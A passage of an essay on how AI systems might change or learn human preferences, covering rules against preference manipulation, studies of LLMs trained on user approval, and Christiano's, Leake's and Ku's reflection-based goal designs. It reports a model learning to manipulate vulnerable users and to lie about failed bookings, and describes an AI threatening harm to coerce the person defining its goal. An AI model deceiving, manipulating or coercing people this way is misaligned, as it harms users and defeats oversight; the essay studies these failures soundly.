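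Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives and creates others. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now but erodes their trust later, so an AI that plans only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead can take the lost trust into account.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose scores should count and find that each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. Their examples are tiny and involve no real users. The difficulty arises even though they assume that the AI already knows a person's possible preferences and how they change, so better brain models would not remove it.

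### Influence on the users of language models

Language models don't read their users' brains, but developers can train them on signs of approval, such as a thumbs-up, which play a similar role. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from users simulated by language models. Some of these users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs or violence, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded this, it learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else normal advice.

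In another task, a booking tool failed and the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. When the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's results on standard safety tests.

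Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would. Most of the tricks exploited wishes that the users already had. One setting came closer to Rewrite, because its users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying a first cigarette. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers concede that this setting was unrealistic, since its users always had a good experience afterwards and rated the chatbot accordingly.

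Some evidence suggests that real users' approval also favours influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One of its examples is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI could distort this person's beliefs by persuading them that the forest is only scrubland, which resembles Deceive. It could also distort their value judgements by pressuring them into thinking that economic needs should come first, which is a mild form of Rewrite.

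Of the severe problems, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. People who leave ratings may not be typical, and the researchers could rarely see what users valued or did afterwards. Still, a developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward some of the conversations most likely to distort users' judgement.

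In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a created craving. They altered the internal activity of a language model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one assigned version every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew somewhat faster over the month.

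Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting diverging from liking. The results fit that interpretation, but sadness is an indirect measure of wanting. Sadness also rose with the cold versions, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The month of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

Flattery can also affect whom people want to talk to. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied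 with its real social life (5.51 against 5.70), although it spent no less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three AIs, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people trusted a sycophantic model 6–9% more than a non-sycophantic one.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports more reassuring results from an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered people and tended to give reasons that supported their initial leanings, but on balance its advice made decisions less polarised. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, and participants did not prefer the extra sycophancy. Ibrahim's participants may have valued agreement more because they were discussing personal troubles, where feeling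 understood matters more than information.

All these effects on real people are modest. None of the experiments trained a model on real people's approval and then tested whether it had made their preferences easier to satisfy. The incentive for a model to change preferences this way is clear in theory, and Williams and colleagues have shown something like it in simulation, but it is too early to say that ordinary chatbots already change what their users want.

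### Whose preferences should count

A rule that froze Anna's preferences would stop Rewrite, but people also change their minds for good reasons. Suppose that after moment 50 Anna learns that a reservoir on the site of the forest would give three villages clean water, and she decides that the water matters more. She might learn this from a villager, or from the AI, if she asks about the site and it answers truthfully. A good rule would stop Rewrite but respect her change of mind in both of these cases.

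| Rule | Rewrite | A villager changes her mind | The AI's true answer changes her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only present preferences | Stops it | Ignores the change | Ignores the change |
| Count only preferences the AI did not cause | Stops it | Respects the change | Ignores the change |
| Require the earlier Anna's approval of any change the AI causes | Stops it if she objects | Respects the change | Depends on what the AI asks her |
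| Require the later Anna's approval | Allows it | Respects the change | Respects the change |
| Require both Annas' approval | Stops it if the earlier Anna objects | Neither forest nor reservoir | Neither forest nor reservoir |
| Limit departure from how she would have developed | Stops it if the limit is tight | Respects the change | A tight limit prevents the answer |

**Present preferences.** The AI scores each option by Anna's preferences on the day it starts work. Rewrite scores 0.1 and Protect scores 0.6, so the AI protects the forest. But it keeps protecting the forest after she has come to want the reservoir, and it may try to change her preferences back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

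The AI could update its goal whenever Anna's preferences change, but then it has a reason to prevent the change. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that she will meet the villager and change her mind, after which the AI will stop protecting the forest and the forest's chance of survival will fall from 0.6 to 0.1. By her current preferences, leaving the meeting to chance is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, and preventing it is worth 0.6. An AI that takes its own future update into account will therefore keep the villager away.

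Serving a person's present preferences can even change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. The AI encourages him, and he becomes a poet but hates it. An AI that follows his original ambition will keep him writing even though he hates it.

**Preferences the AI did not cause.** The AI could predict how Anna's preferences would have developed without it, and serve those. Without the AI, nobody would rewrite her, so Rewrite gains nothing. If the villager changes her mind, the change counts, because it would have happened anyway. But if Anna learned about the reservoir only from the AI, the AI would be serving a hypothetical Anna who had never heard of the reservoir. The real Anna could fairly object, and after years of living with an AI, she might have little in common with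 the hypothetical one.

**The earlier self's approval.** People often have views about how they might change. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. Sotala's approval test relies on views like these. It rules out Rewrite if Anna objects to it, as most people presumably would.

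The test works less well for the AI's honest answer. If the AI asks Anna whether it may tell her something that will make her give up the forest, she may refuse. If it describes the same conversation by asking whether she wants to know the relevant facts even if they change her mind, she will probably agree. Approving how preferences change seems more sensible than approving a particular result, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a preference about moving from one set of preferences to another.

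**The later self's approval** is no protection by itself, because the rewritten Anna is entirely satisfied. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human feedback resembles this rule, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

**Requiring approval from both** the earlier and the later Anna stops Rewrite if the earlier one objects. But after an honest change of mind, the AI can do little, because the earlier Anna rejects the reservoir and the later one rejects protecting the forest.

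Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter version called ParetoUD. A plan is permissible only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. The AI must choose a permissible plan that can't be improved on. Another plan improves on it if the person would rate the other plan higher in some of these states and lower in none. Suppose the forest has a 0.1 chance of surviving if the AI does nothing. The original Anna rates doing nothing at 0.1 and Protect at 0.6, so she prefers Protect. But an AI that can rewrite her could produce an Anna who wants the forest cleared. That Anna would rate doing nothing at 0.9 and Protect at 0.4, which makes Protect impermissible even if she never exists. An AI with more power to change people must find plans that satisfy more of these possible versions of them.

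Rewrite can even pass the test if Anna cares only about the forest, because it leaves the forest with the same 0.1 chance as doing nothing. If she also minds being rewritten, even slightly, Rewrite fails.

**A limit on departure.** Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose to limit how much. Their "bounded influence" constraint compares a person's expected preferences under the AI's plan with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor:

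Σ *d*(average θ at moment *t* with the AI, average θ at *t* under the baseline) ≤ *B*

Here *d* measures distance, and *B* is the total influence allowed over the period. A second limit applies to the distance at each moment.

Let θ be the weight Anna gives to the forest, which is 1 at first and 0 after Rewrite, and suppose it would have stayed at 1 without the AI. Rewriting her after moment 10 uses up 90 units of influence. Telling her the truth about the reservoir after moment 50 uses up 50 if that also reduces θ to 0. A limit of 60 allows the truthful answer and forbids the early rewrite, but it also allows the AI to rewrite her after moment 50, because the constraint measures how far her preferences have moved regardless of how the AI moved them.

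Using averages also leaves some influence undetected. Suppose someone would have given the forest a weight of 0.5. An AI could toss a coin and make her either a fanatical defender of the forest, with a weight of 1, or wholly indifferent to it, with a weight of 0. The average would still be 0.5, so the measured influence would be zero. One of Carroll and colleagues' eight rules avoids this by requiring every possible way her preferences could develop to remain exactly as likely as it would be without the AI. In most of their examples, only doing nothing satisfies that rule. It might well forbid Protect, since Anna would probably grow fonder of a forest she could still walk in.

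Kanwal and Tran add other constraints, but these offer little protection against Rewrite. One forbids the AI to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This should rule out Deceive but not Rewrite, which involves no false belief. Another requires the person to endorse the whole course of events at the end, and Anna would endorse it once her preferences had been rewritten. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open. They also concede that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when someone's preferences are already developing badly, as in addiction. If Anna smoked, helping her lose the craving would count as influence, just as giving her one would.

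Carroll and colleagues explain why such rules don't work well. They keep the mathematics of the conspiracy example and change only the story, and in some of the new stories the influence seems desirable. A designer therefore can't always tell from the mathematics alone whether a change is acceptable. Anna's honest changes of mind differ from Rewrite because she learned something true and had a reason to change. To use that difference, the designer would have to specify what counts as a reason, perhaps by asking which changes Anna would reach through her own reflection.

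## Correcting preferences through simulated reflection

Anna could have a good reason to stop wanting to preserve the forest even if nobody influences her, because some of her beliefs about it may be wrong. Suppose she wants it to survive mainly because she thinks a rare woodpecker nests there, but the birds moved to a wood across the valley years ago. An AI that serves her present preference will protect the forest instead of the wood where the birds now live.

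Her preferences may also conflict. She may prefer saving the forest to building a reservoir, the reservoir to a bigger sawmill, and, once somebody mentions her brother's job, the bigger sawmill to saving the forest. No utility function can represent all three preferences, because each option would need a higher number than the next, and the last a higher number than the first. An AI has to drop at least one of the preferences, and the preferences themselves don't indicate which.

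Idealisation is meant to deal with both problems. A friend could quickly correct Anna's mistake about the woodpeckers, but she has thousands of other beliefs, and learning more facts may not settle which side of a conflict should prevail. Christiano and Ku both leave that decision to mathematical models of how Anna would think if she thought longer or better.

### Christiano's hypothetical thinker

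Christiano's formalisation is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which designers specify a procedure for arriving at a goal instead of the goal itself. For Anna, the procedure starts with a model of her, the simplest program that fits a long record of her behaviour. The designers also specify exactly a hypothetical environment in which the modelled Anna has vast computing power and centuries to think. She can run experiments, build tools or argue with copies of herself. The AI's goal is defined as whatever she finally outputs.

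*Indirect decision theory* writes the same idea as a utility function:

U(*w*) = how good Anna would judge the world *w* to be after ideal reflection

The AI then takes the action with the highest expected U. In the 2012 version, the modelled Anna outputs a single number rather than a function. She can still make the number depend on the real world, for example by using her computers to work out what happens there and scoring the outcome. The AI then has to improve the real world to raise the number.

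The goal is well defined even if nobody ever runs this procedure. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is definite even though nobody will ever count the primes, and mathematicians can estimate it very accurately. About one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the whole numbers in that range is prime.

An AI could similarly estimate Anna's output without simulating her centuries of thought. Christiano hoped that if people can reason about where such a process would lead, an AI as clever as they are can do so too. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that Anna would still care only about the forest, and gives the other 10% to her deciding that only her pleasure matters. With the invented pleasure scores of 0.5 for Protect and 1.0 for Stimulate:

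Protect: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59

Stimulate: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19

The estimate can be very rough, since Protect wins whenever the first probability is above 0.5.

An early AI might not manage even that. *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* objects that designs like Christiano's seem to require superhuman power before the AI can solve its philosophical problems, and that a system is hard to test when nobody understands how it reaches its answers. Christiano later accepted part of this, saying it was unclear whether an AI able to acquire power could also reason about such an abstract definition. An AI that tried to improve its estimate by brute force might also use up enormous resources, including things Anna would have told it to leave alone.

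Christiano called the goal "not terrible", meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without any restrictions. He knew of no earlier precise goal that passed this test. Maximising pleasure fails because it obviously leads to wireheading, which Anna could also see on reflection and exclude. But Christiano didn't think the formalisation was an adequate solution to controlling AI, and he said that nobody would want to run an AI with this goal. The formalisation was useful because it was precise enough for critics to identify exactly where it would go wrong.

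### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, instead identifies the reflecting person through two computer files. Anna receives one file with a question in it, works for, say, a week, and saves her answer in the other. The AI's goal depends on what she would have written if the first file had contained a different question. Leake offered QACI, which only has to locate the two files, as an alternative to PreDCA because it seemed hard to predict whether PreDCA's mathematics would pick out the part of the user's mind whose utility function we would want.

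That is harder than it sounds, because the AI starts from a mathematical description of the whole world, which has no folders or file names. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a "carver" function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else. It also supplies a way to extract data located "in the same way" in another world, and a way to put different data in its place. Then:

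answer(*q*) = the data extracted at the answer's location, in the world where *q* has replaced the question

Most carvings would extract garbage from other worlds, but the hope is that the right ones work often enough to outweigh the noise. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents*, from the research organisation Orthogonal, lists work on this difficulty as the "blob location problem". Leake and Persson, who did this work at Orthogonal, say in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* that they believe their mathematics has most of the critical details filled in. Orthogonal calls QACI its best candidate for a goal that would lead to good worlds, but it would also have to design an AI that can take such a goal as input and pursue it.

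A week is too short to settle what one values, but Anna's answer can include notes for her to read as part of the next question. A long chain of such weeks would give her something like Christiano's centuries of reflection. Each week starts with the same Anna on the same day, so she doesn't age or become lonelier. But she has to rely on notes from hundreds of earlier weeks, and she may not have time to check them.

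### Ku's many continuations

Ku's design is closer to what Porter asked for, an idealisation of human decision-making by its own criteria. On Ku's account, Anna's brain already contains standards for revising her values, namely her higher-order preferences. Ku suspects that in humans these amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgements have been adjusted until they fit together.

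A brain's "rational utility function" is the one its decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by these standards, without unrelated distortions of value. Ku first tried to extract the standards and apply them directly, but concluded that the brain is too messy. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the final version simulates all possible continuations of a person, meaning all the ways their mind might develop from now on. It then combines the resulting utility functions as if they belonged to members of a parliament, giving each a weight that depends on:

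- optimality, or how well the continuation's decisions about what to value meet the person's own higher-order standards
- agential identity, or how far the continuation has avoided distortion and is still the same agent
- likelihood, or how probable it is that the person would develop in this way

The table applies this to three continuations of Anna. The weights are invented, and the example simply multiplies them.

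| Continuation | Optimality | Agential identity | Likelihood | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies the facts and still wants the forest to survive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.324 | 87% |
| Tries an electrode and comes to want only the current | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1% |
| Argues herself into valuing only contentment | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 11% |

If only likelihood counted, the last two continuations would have 60% of the weight. With contentment treated as pleasure, Stimulate would score 0.64 and Protect 0.54. With all three weights, Protect scores 0.59 and Stimulate 0.21. Likelihood is still useful because a mind can develop in vastly more strange ways than ordinary ones, and without it the strange ones might outweigh the ordinary ones just because there are more of them.

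Ku's first version combined rankings of outcomes, which an AI can't use to weigh risks. Anna may rank the whole forest above half of it and half above none, but this doesn't determine whether she would prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of all or nothing. Ku agreed in discussion that the preferences would have to cover lotteries, meaning options with stated probabilities.

Ku defines a distortion as any change in a person's values that doesn't come from satisfying their higher-order standards, such as a change due to noise, bias or mere association. A commenter objected that distortions are much of what makes a person unique. If everyone were corrected towards the same rational norm, Anna's reflection might lead to the same values as anybody else's.

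Ku replied that she mostly doesn't believe in norms that hold for all agents. She expects human standards to overlap a good deal because of our shared evolution, and to differ somewhat because of upbringing and surroundings. Even two people with identical standards could end up with different values if the standards take into account where each person starts.

This reply is stronger than it first appears, because Ku uses agential identity to judge what happens in a simulation, not to correct the person's preferences beforehand. Anna may love the forest only by association, because she spent happy summers there. That love is part of her starting point, and it stays unless her own standards reject it. But if a simulated Anna spent ten happy summers in another wood and came to love that one, the new love would count as a distortion. Ku's rule keeps the attachments Anna has already formed by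 accident but discounts similar ones formed in the simulation, unless she has a higher-order standard that welcomes new attachments. Many people probably have such a standard, though they may never have put it into words.

### Wireheading inside the simulation

A modelled Anna with centuries to reflect could build a simulated electrode and use it on herself. In Christiano's design, only her output determines the AI's goal, so her pleasure in the simulation would not itself become the goal. If she were too blissful to output anything, the AI would have no usable goal. But if she came to value only the electrode's current and gave that as her output, the AI would stimulate the real Anna.

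Christiano's definition has no rule against wireheading, since the goal is whatever Anna outputs. The designers could leave electrodes out of the simulated environment, but a computer that can simulate a brain can also search for pictures or arguments that would change one. Christiano lets the deliberation continue until it has probably converged. A wireheaded person would pass that test sooner than anyone else, because someone perfectly content has no reason to reconsider. The designers could require several separate copies of Anna to agree, and let one that has never used the electrode veto the result. That might work, but it adds a rule to the definition, and somebody has to decide in advance which copies to trust.

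Persuasion is harder to exclude because reflection consists largely of arguments. Anna's conclusions might depend on which philosopher she reads first. One suggested remedy is to show her how each possible reading order would affect her and ask what she thinks. If she judged one order fairer than the others, an AI could use that judgement. But her judgement could depend on how the orders were presented, and she might have no view about which presentation was fair.

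In QACI, every week begins with the same unaltered brain, so the effects of stimulation can't carry over from one week to the next, but an argument can, through the notes. Suppose Anna opens her file and reads, in her own style, that after 300 weeks of careful thought she has concluded that only contentment matters. She can't repeat 300 weeks of work in seven days, so she may accept the conclusion and pass it on with her endorsement added. How well QACI protects against drift therefore depends on how sceptical she is of her own earlier conclusions.

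Ku's weight for agential identity is low for a continuation in which the electrode changes Anna's values. The current bypasses her standards, which Ku counts as a distortion. Self-persuasion is also a distortion if a simulated Anna repeats a soothing phrase until she believes it, but not if each step in her argument satisfies her own standards. In that case the continuation keeps a high weight.

Suppose one of Anna's standards is to give up wanting what she can't have, a respectable standard similar to one the Stoics taught. A continuation that applies it to a forest with a poor chance of survival will stop wanting the forest to survive and feel at peace. It scores well on both optimality and agential identity, and if most continuations go the same way, the AI will have no reason to protect the trees. Ku would presumably say that this is what Anna really values. The present Anna might accept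 every step of the reasoning and still be appalled by the conclusion. Ku's design would act on the conclusion anyway, unless Anna also has a higher-order standard that lets her reject an argument because of its conclusion.

The weights also depend on whether the program has identified Anna's standards correctly. If it mistakes a craving for a standard, satisfying the craving counts as rational improvement, and the electrode gets a high weight.

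A subtler version of the problem appears in Christiano's later work, which replaces the hypothetical environment with futures that the AI could actually bring about. People in those futures live under the AI's protection and say what they want to happen next. If every answer shows that the AI has done badly, it goes back and explores a different future. But people who discover that something went wrong in their past may not want to report it, because then the AI would never bring about their world. They have a reason to claim they are satisfied, even though nobody has drugged or deceived them. Christiano says it isn't clear how to handle this.

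### Whether the AI could influence its own goal

The modelled Anna would want to know how the AI will use what she writes, and with enough computing power she could simulate the AI to find out. The AI can therefore influence her by adopting a policy, knowing that she will take it into account, even though it can't send a message into a mathematical definition.

The AI can expect a score of at most 0.6 if she defines the goal as the forest's survival, but it gets a perfect score whatever it does if she outputs a constant 1. It might therefore adopt a policy of wrecking the forest unless she outputs the constant, and she might give in to save the trees. One commenter considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, because it applies to anything the hypothetical person might output.

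One reply is that Anna should receive no input and should never run the AI inside the simulation. The AI should affect the world's score, but not how the score is defined. If Anna never finds out what the AI would do, a threat can't influence her. Others answered that she might have good reason to predict the AI's behaviour, since this could reveal a disastrous loophole in her definition before it is too late. They thought she could wait until she knew how to do so safely.

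The ban seems the better starting rule, but the designers would have trouble enforcing it because a general-purpose computer that can simulate brains and experiments can also simulate an AI. They would have to rely on Anna to resist looking.

*An argument against indirect normativity* includes an exchange about whether a distant agent could take control of the AI by blackmail. One participant accepts that this is possible, but points out that it is true of any AI whose way of making decisions responds to such threats, whether or not its goal came from simulated reflection. The participant adds that nobody yet knew how to describe an AI that would reliably be immune. Blackmail is therefore a serious problem for AI design, but a weak reason to define the goal some other way.

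### Isolation and company

Ku sees dangers in Christiano's design even if nobody outside interferes. In a 2021 discussion, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, she asks whether the simulated people would grow wiser or keep their moral blind spots. Their strange surroundings might drive them subtly insane, or they might gradually become different people whose values no longer reflect the originals'. Simulating a whole person reproduces their biases along with their reasoning, and she regards safeguards against this as attempts to compensate for bad input. She would prefer to isolate the reasoning and extrapolate only that.

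Nobody knows what centuries of solitary thought would do to a person. Christiano came to see this as a concern, though a smaller one than whether the AI could reason about the definition at all, and it is partly why he switched to relying on people living in the real world. In another debate, a critic of his approach argued that human thinking tends to diverge without experiments or proofs to check it, as it has in politics and religion. Somebody then asked what would be wrong with an AI that keeps a group of people safe in a sealed box for a hundred years before asking them what to do. A defender of this idea suggested that the box could grow into a small city and later a country, and argued that its people would be no more likely to get stuck than people deliberating anywhere else.

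Even the choice of what to simulate can affect the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers hunger, which makes its author less charitable and less able to think clearly, so perhaps a model should leave it out. But being able to suffer hunger may help make people care about others who are hungry. A designer could also include hunger but forbid the simulated person to make decisions while hungry. To choose among these options, designers must decide what matters to ethical reasoning before the reflection starts. They must also choose in advance how long the simulation runs, although its length would matter less if the person's views eventually settled.

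If the views settle in slightly the wrong place, a powerful AI could make the error much worse. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* appeals to Goodhart's law, which says that a good measure tends to become a bad one when somebody optimises it. Suppose the reflecting Anna sums up what she wants as the number of healthy trees on the site. This is a reasonable measure for any forest she has seen, but an AI that maximises it may replace the old forest with a plantation packed as densely as trees will grow. The right answer may be so conspicuous that almost anybody would find it given enough time, but the post describes this as too uncertain to bet the future on.

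Other people also influence how a person reflects. One of Ku's questioners suggested that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they are part of, meaning social competitions in which people gain or lose standing for their opinions. In some of these games, people gain standing by refusing to reconsider. If Anna's friends treat any doubt about the forest as betrayal, she may want to keep her view fixed and never reflect on it.

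Ku answers that status games are one more source of bias. Her method would discount their effects and follow only correct reasoning from the standards people implicitly appeal to when they reflect. This works if Anna's refusal is an ordinary desire that her deeper standards would reject. But she may have absorbed "never reconsider a loyalty" as a higher-order standard. Ku says such a standard isn't a distortion even if reflection eventually rejects it, and compares it to a reason that other reasons can overrule. Whether anything overrules it in Anna's case depends on her other standards, which probably came from her friends too.

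Another critic thinks that failures like these make simulated reflection unsuitable as a definition of human values. We can already describe how the process might go wrong, through social pressure or through people becoming twisted in their ideal environment, so we must have some idea of a person's values that doesn't depend on the output of the process. A good definition would include that idea. This point seems right, though limited. Ku's distortion weight is an attempt to write down part of the idea, while Christiano's definition leaves it out unless the designers build it into the environment.

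### Porter's objection

Porter complained that Christiano had formalised how to outsource the problem without addressing the problem itself. He described the design as one imaginary function that turns a researcher into a causal model and another that gets the solution from the model. He said it did not specify at all how people actually make choices or how to idealise those choices. He thought researchers should work on neuroscience and decision theory directly, instead of imagining how simulated people would do it for them.

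Defenders replied that nobody needs to build the simulated researchers. An AI with modest hardware could take the definition as its goal and would only have to make educated guesses about the output, much as people guess what they will think tomorrow. One defender said that so far he saw a promising approach only to the indirect problem, but that he would gladly switch to the direct problem if Porter found a promising approach to it.

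The reply answers the charge that the scheme needs impossible technology. It doesn't help a designer who wants to know, before switching the AI on, whether Anna would, on reflection, protect the forest or endorse the electrode. Christiano's definition assumes that her thinking would go well but includes no theory of how she reflects.

Ku's design meets Porter's demand more directly, because it states how to get from a brain to its corrected values. One reader of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* welcomed it as important work but doubted that anybody knows how to do steps like mapping each brain to the values of its rational self. Ku's account also relies on a particular theory of what moral claims mean, and one of her questioners preferred Christiano's design because it takes fewer positions on such matters. Ku sympathizes with the worry that an AI built on such a theory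 might be brittle. To guard against this, she would check whether the theory matches what people mean by "ought", make the AI show its work, and test it on unrelated philosophical problems. The people checking would have to rely on their present, uncorrected judgement.
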